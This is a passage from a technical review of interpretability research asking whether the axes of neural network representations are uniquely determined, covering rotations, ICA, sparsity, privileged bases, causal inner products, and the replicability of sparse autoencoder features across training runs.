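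Linear probes identified the mean with 87 to 99 percent accuracy, depending on the layer, but steering straight along the difference between the probe directions for 300 and 700 also distorted the predictions. When Sarfati and colleagues changed the steering direction gradually with the mean, the standard deviation stayed steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of means farther along the curve, which suggests that no single direction tracks the mean over the whole range.

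The researchers also tested whether separate curves for the mean and the standard deviation could be combined to predict the activation for new pairs of values. They fitted each curve while holding the other quantity constant, then added the two displacements. The predictions missed the true averages, so the separate curves were not enough to locate activations when both quantities changed at once.

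## What singles out one set of axes

The steering benchmark of Appapogu and colleagues used random coordinates with the same spread in every direction. Any other perpendicular axes for the same subspace would have produced the same distribution of steered activations, so the benchmark tested subspaces, not the axes within them. Counting dimensions doesn't identify the axes either. If a representation fills a plane, infinitely many pairs of directions could serve as its axes.

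### Turning two axes by 45 degrees

Suppose an analysis places four animals on two axes, which a researcher labels "large" and "tame". Turning both axes by 45 degrees replaces the coordinates (x, y) with

x′ = (x + y) / √2 and y′ = (y − x) / √2

| Animal | Large | Tame | New first axis | New second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Bear | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Hamster | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
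| Hedgehog | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

On both maps, the cow is 2 from the bear and 2.83 from the hedgehog. The variance is 1 along every axis, old or new, so the total is 2 on each map. But all eight coordinates have changed, and the old labels no longer fit. The new first axis runs from hedgehog to cow and could be labelled "useful to farmers". The second runs from bear to hamster and could be labelled "safe to keep indoors".

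Any quantity that depends only on distances, such as the participation ratio or a TwoNN estimate, is the same for both maps, so preferring one pair of axes requires a further assumption. Colour matching allows at least as much freedom in the choice of primaries.

### Variance, independence, sparsity and sign

PCA assumes that the right axes are perpendicular and differ in variance. It can't choose between the two animal maps, because the variance is 1 in every direction. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause almost as much trouble. For n points from a Gaussian distribution in a plane, the standard error of the first component's angle, in radians, is roughly

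√(λ₁λ₂ / n) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

With 1,000 points and eigenvalues of 2 and 1, this is 2.6 degrees. With eigenvalues of 1.1 and 1, it is 19 degrees, so a researcher could easily name the axes of the same plane differently after seeing a second sample.

Independent component analysis (ICA) instead looks for axes whose coordinates are statistically independent. On the original map, an animal's size gives no information about its tameness, but on the rotated map, an animal at 1.41 on the first axis must be at 0 on the second. ICA would choose the original axes. ICA needs non-Gaussian data, because a Gaussian cloud with equal variances is round and its coordinates are independent at every angle. For linear mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian sources, a 1994 proof shows that the sources are identifiable, apart from their order, sign and scale.

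A sparsity rule selects axes on which most coordinates are zero. For the four animals, it selects the rotated axes, whereas ICA, also a reasonable rule, selects the original ones. Each animal has only one non-zero coordinate on the rotated axes, and the absolute values of the coordinates add up to 5.7, compared with 8 on the original axes.

The odour factorisation and the odd-one-out embeddings both ban negative coordinates. This rules out rotations only if some items have one quality and lack the other. For example, if two items are at (2, 0) and (0, 2), any small turn of the axes makes a coordinate negative, but if they are at (2, 1) and (1, 2), the axes can turn by up to 26.6 degrees either way before that happens.

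Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, compared several of these rules on a case with a known answer. They built 28 artificial edge detectors that differed in frequency, angle and phase (which side of the edge is dark). They then generated images for points along each recovered axis and judged by eye what changed. ICA recovered all three properties, PCA missed angle, and non-negative factorisation recovered none. In the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, ICA recovered all seven expected properties and PCA recovered five. The researchers warn that judging such images invites confirmation bias. The results favour independence for simple edge and colour detectors, which are very different from the concepts people try to name in language models.

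### Independent factors that mix nonlinearly

ICA's guarantee fails when factors can combine nonlinearly, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Suppose independent factors z produce the data through an unknown function, x = g(z). For two or more factors, infinitely many invertible functions f leave the distribution of z unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. The new factors f(z) are as independent as the old ones, and they produce the same data if g is changed to match.

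For two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, one such function takes three steps:

1. Convert each factor to the matching point of a normal distribution. The factors (0.9, 0.5) become (1.28, 0).
2. Turn the axes by 45 degrees, which gives (0.91, −0.91).
3. Convert back to the even spread, which gives (0.82, 0.18).

The point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is, so raising only the first factor from 0.5 to 0.9 changes both new coordinates. No analysis of the data alone can determine which pair of coordinates is the original.

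Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets whose true factors they knew. The random seed and training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They conclude that the task needs assumptions about both the model and the data, not that it is hopeless. For a curved sheet of activations, this means that even knowing the sheet perfectly doesn't determine its coordinates.

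### Operations on single units

The network's own computation can supply an assumption that the data can't. In a network with only linear layers, it supplies none. As *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out, rotating a layer's output by a matrix O and undoing the rotation in the next layer changes nothing:

W₂W₁x = W₂O⁻¹OW₁x

Most networks, however, also apply a function to each unit separately. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns the activation (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same activation becomes (0, −1.41), ReLU turns it into (0, 0), and rotating back leaves (0, 0). The result depends on which axes ReLU is applied along, so the axes of the units have a special role.

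*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a "privileged basis", where a basis is any set of directions used as coordinates. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with single units but doesn't guarantee it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) also traces privileged directions to the activation functions.

The residual stream of a transformer is a harder case because researchers have usually taken its axes to be arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to doubt this. Some operations in a transformer act on each coordinate separately, and so does Adam, a popular training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Researchers have to measure whether this is enough to align features with units.

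### Angles depend on the inner product

Perpendicular axes look like a safer thing to report than individual labels, but angles involve a choice too. An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number, and lengths and angles follow from it. The dot product is the usual one. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training a language model doesn't single it out. In the model's last step, the probability of the next word y after a text x is proportional to

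exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is a vector that the model stores for the word. Multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, and all the probabilities stay the same.

The angles between directions don't single out one set of axes. Suppose the male–female direction among the word vectors is (1, 0) and the English–French direction is (1, 1), 45 degrees apart. Multiplying the word vectors by the matrix A, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), turns these directions into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Activations are multiplied by the inverse transpose of A, so an activation of (2, 1) becomes (2, 3). Its dot products with the two directions are 2 and 3 before and after the change, so the model makes the same predictions.

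Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product by meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show this for gender and language. A causal inner product makes all such pairs perpendicular. The researchers also assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and arrive at

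⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors. This is the ordinary dot product after whitening, the same step that weakened the match between semantic axes and human ratings.

Even these assumptions don't determine a unique inner product. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 adjustable numbers, and making d concepts perpendicular fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them, which leaves d free. Park and colleagues set these d numbers to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.

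With this inner product, the same vector can be used both to read a concept and to steer it. In Llama 2 7B, pairs of words that differed in one concept lined up with a shared direction for 26 of 27 concepts, and most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular to each other under the new inner product. Steering towards "female" after the words "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, but did not change the odds between "King" and "king", which differ only in capitalisation.

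*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this kind of perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. The objection is reasonable, because the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a typical magnitude of about 0.016, so near-zero cosines are likely under many inner products and for many meaningless directions. The steering results are better evidence because they depend on how the direction affects the output.

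### Which representations count as the same

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, extend the argument from angles to everything researchers measure. They hold that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ in which changes to a representation they treat as merely redescribing it. A group is a set of changes that can be combined and undone, such as all rotations. A claim that depends on a group should be equally true of every version of the representation that the group's changes can produce.

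| Changes treated as redescription | Quantities that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Exact rank, the span of a set of directions, canonical correlations |
| Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and shift | Angles between directions, participation ratio, intrinsic dimension estimates |
| Rotation, reflection and shift | Distances, lengths, the size of a steering vector |
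| Reordering the axes and flipping their signs | The sparsity penalty on the coordinates |

The table shows how much a sparsity penalty adds, since it is the only entry that a rotation would alter.

Different versions of the hypothesis treat a concept as a displacement (such as the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man"), a readout (which a linear probe provides), one term in a sum of many feature directions, or a whole subspace. Researchers often compare displacements and readouts directly because both are lists of d numbers, but taking a cosine between them requires an inner product, since the two respond differently to rescaling. If the first coordinate of every activation grows tenfold, the first entry of a displacement also grows tenfold, while the matching probe weight has to shrink to a tenth to keep the probe's output the same.

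Yao and colleagues find such shifts within single analyses. In well-known work on a refusal direction, the researchers added a vector to the activations at its full length, and elsewhere scaled the same vector to length one to remove it from the activations. Both interventions worked, but only the first depends on the vector's length, so they are evidence about two different objects.

Sometimes the network's design determines the group of transformations. An attention layer compares query vectors with key vectors by taking their dot products. In ordinary dot-product attention, one can transform all the keys and make a compensating change to the queries without affecting any output. This can change the cosines between keys, so the function the model computes doesn't determine those cosines. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines, could therefore discard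 different keys in two models that compute the same function.

Yao and colleagues accept the obvious reply that training produces one particular model, whose geometry is a fact about that model. They add that any broader claim requires showing that the geometry recurs across random initializations and training runs.

### Neurons compared with other directions

If axes are arbitrary, separately trained networks should share a subspace but not the units within it. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that single units in image classifiers matched above chance between networks with different random starts, designs and training images. Many standard comparisons can't detect this because they use only distances. In simulations described in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025), rotated copies of a representation scored as nearly identical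 to the original under representational similarity analysis, while their scores on a measure based on sparse components fell as the rotation grew.

De Varda and colleagues ran a similar test on 12 language models:

1. Record two models' activations for the same 627 sentences.
2. For each unit in one model, find the unit in the other that correlates with it most strongly on a training set of sentences.
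3. Measure the correlation of each pair on held-out sentences and average the results.
4. Rotate one model's activations at random and repeat.

The average correlation between Pythia-160M and the other models fell from 0.27 for the original units to 0.25 after a random rotation, with a drop in all 12 comparisons. Matching units to single fMRI voxels in people reading the same sentences gave weaker correlations, which fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Matches with labelled properties, such as grammaticality and ratings of emotion, also weakened after rotation.

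de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical", since the best rotation they could find matched far better than the original units did. The emphasis belongs on "partially". A random rotation kept more than 90 percent of the correlation between models, so most of what two units share could also be found along random directions.

A unit that recurs across models isn't necessarily easy to interpret. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored directions by an automatic measure of how similar their five most strongly activating images looked. In an early 256-unit layer of an image classifier, directions through the centres of clusters of activations scored higher than single units and higher than directions from PCA, ICA, non-negative factorisation and an SAE. Cluster directions also scored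 higher than single neurons in two sets of macaque recordings. In fMRI data, they carried over between people and between scanning sessions better than single voxels did.

The advantage of clusters was already present in untrained networks, so it isn't evidence that training created those directions. Similar images tend to produce similar activations in any network, and clustering groups them together. The score also rates each direction separately, so it doesn't measure completeness, meaning whether a set of directions keeps all the information. The full set of 256 units does, but so does any rotation of it, so completeness isn't a reason to prefer the units either. Completeness can only distinguish between sets of directions when a researcher keeps a selection of them or, as with SAEs, an approximate reconstruction.

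### SAEs from different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same activations from Pythia 160M, in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. For each feature, an SAE has one vector that detects it and another that it adds to the reconstruction. They paired the features one to one across the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both kinds of vector. Only 42 percent were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

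With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear explanations that predicted well where they would be active, so a feature that is easy to name can still be missing from another run. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher for an older SAE design. Training can settle in many different local optima, as Paulo and Belrose point out, even though a sparsity penalty should leave only the order and signs of the axes undetermined.

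Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAE features are basic units, meaning that they form a unique and complete set and can't be divided further. To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. In GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. Adding such features tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so that SAE had been missing information.

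To test whether features can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained one SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of another. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, fame and Germany. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions, so the splits are far from exact.

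Sparsity favours such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, uses two features to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of all nine combinations uses one. The larger dictionary is sparser, although the network may treat colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

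In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Features reappeared more often than in Paulo and Belrose's work, but the SAEs were smaller, the model was different, and a match required only the reconstruction vectors to agree. Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A GPT-2 with random weights had almost no stable features, although automatic explanations of its features could still score well.

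The leading directions spanned by the unstable features in one run also captured much of the unstable features in other runs, so these features were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but each of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because different runs divided the plane differently.

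The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than the artificial example. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 460, or 60 percent of the layer's 768 units. A random subspace of that size would capture 60 percent of the variance of any set of features, so the overlap between runs has to be judged against that baseline. Comparing one run's unstable features with another run's stable features would also show whether the shared subspace is specific to unstable features.

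### Testing the subspace and the axes separately

Two runs can agree on a subspace and disagree on every axis in it. Let u₁ to u_k be perpendicular directions of length 1 from one run, and v₁ to v_k those from another. The overlap of the two subspaces is

overlap = (1/k) Σ (uᵢ · vⱼ)², summed over all i and j

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and about k/d if they are random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. Rotating the axes within either subspace doesn't change it. The two pairs of axes for the four animals have an overlap of 1, even though every axis is 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart.

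A researcher can test the subspace on held-out data by fitting two runs on different sets of inputs, then projecting activations from a third set onto the second run's subspace. The share of the projected variance that also lies in the first run's subspace measures how well the subspace replicates. Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions give the chance level. A PCA subspace of the same size is a stricter baseline, because any method may recover the directions with the most variance.

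Testing the axes takes a different comparison:

1. Pair each axis from one run with the axis from the other run that correlates with it most strongly on the training inputs.
2. Measure the correlation of each pair on held-out inputs.
3. Rotate the second run's axes at random within their own subspace, and repeat the pairing and scoring many times.

If the original axes score no better than the rotated ones, only the subspace has replicated. Pairing and scoring axes on the same inputs would inflate the scores, because the pairs would be chosen partly for chance agreement on those inputs.

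The rotations are a better standard than a fixed cut-off. In a shared plane, every direction lies within 45 degrees of one of two perpendicular axes, ignoring sign. Its cosine with that axis is therefore at least 0.707, which passes a threshold of 0.7 whatever the axes are. In a shared ten-dimensional subspace, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.6 with its closest axis. Dictionaries with more directions than dimensions make chance matches even more likely.

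Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, trained every run on the same text, so their figures measure only the effect of the random start. If the text also varied, axes that depend on it would replicate less often.
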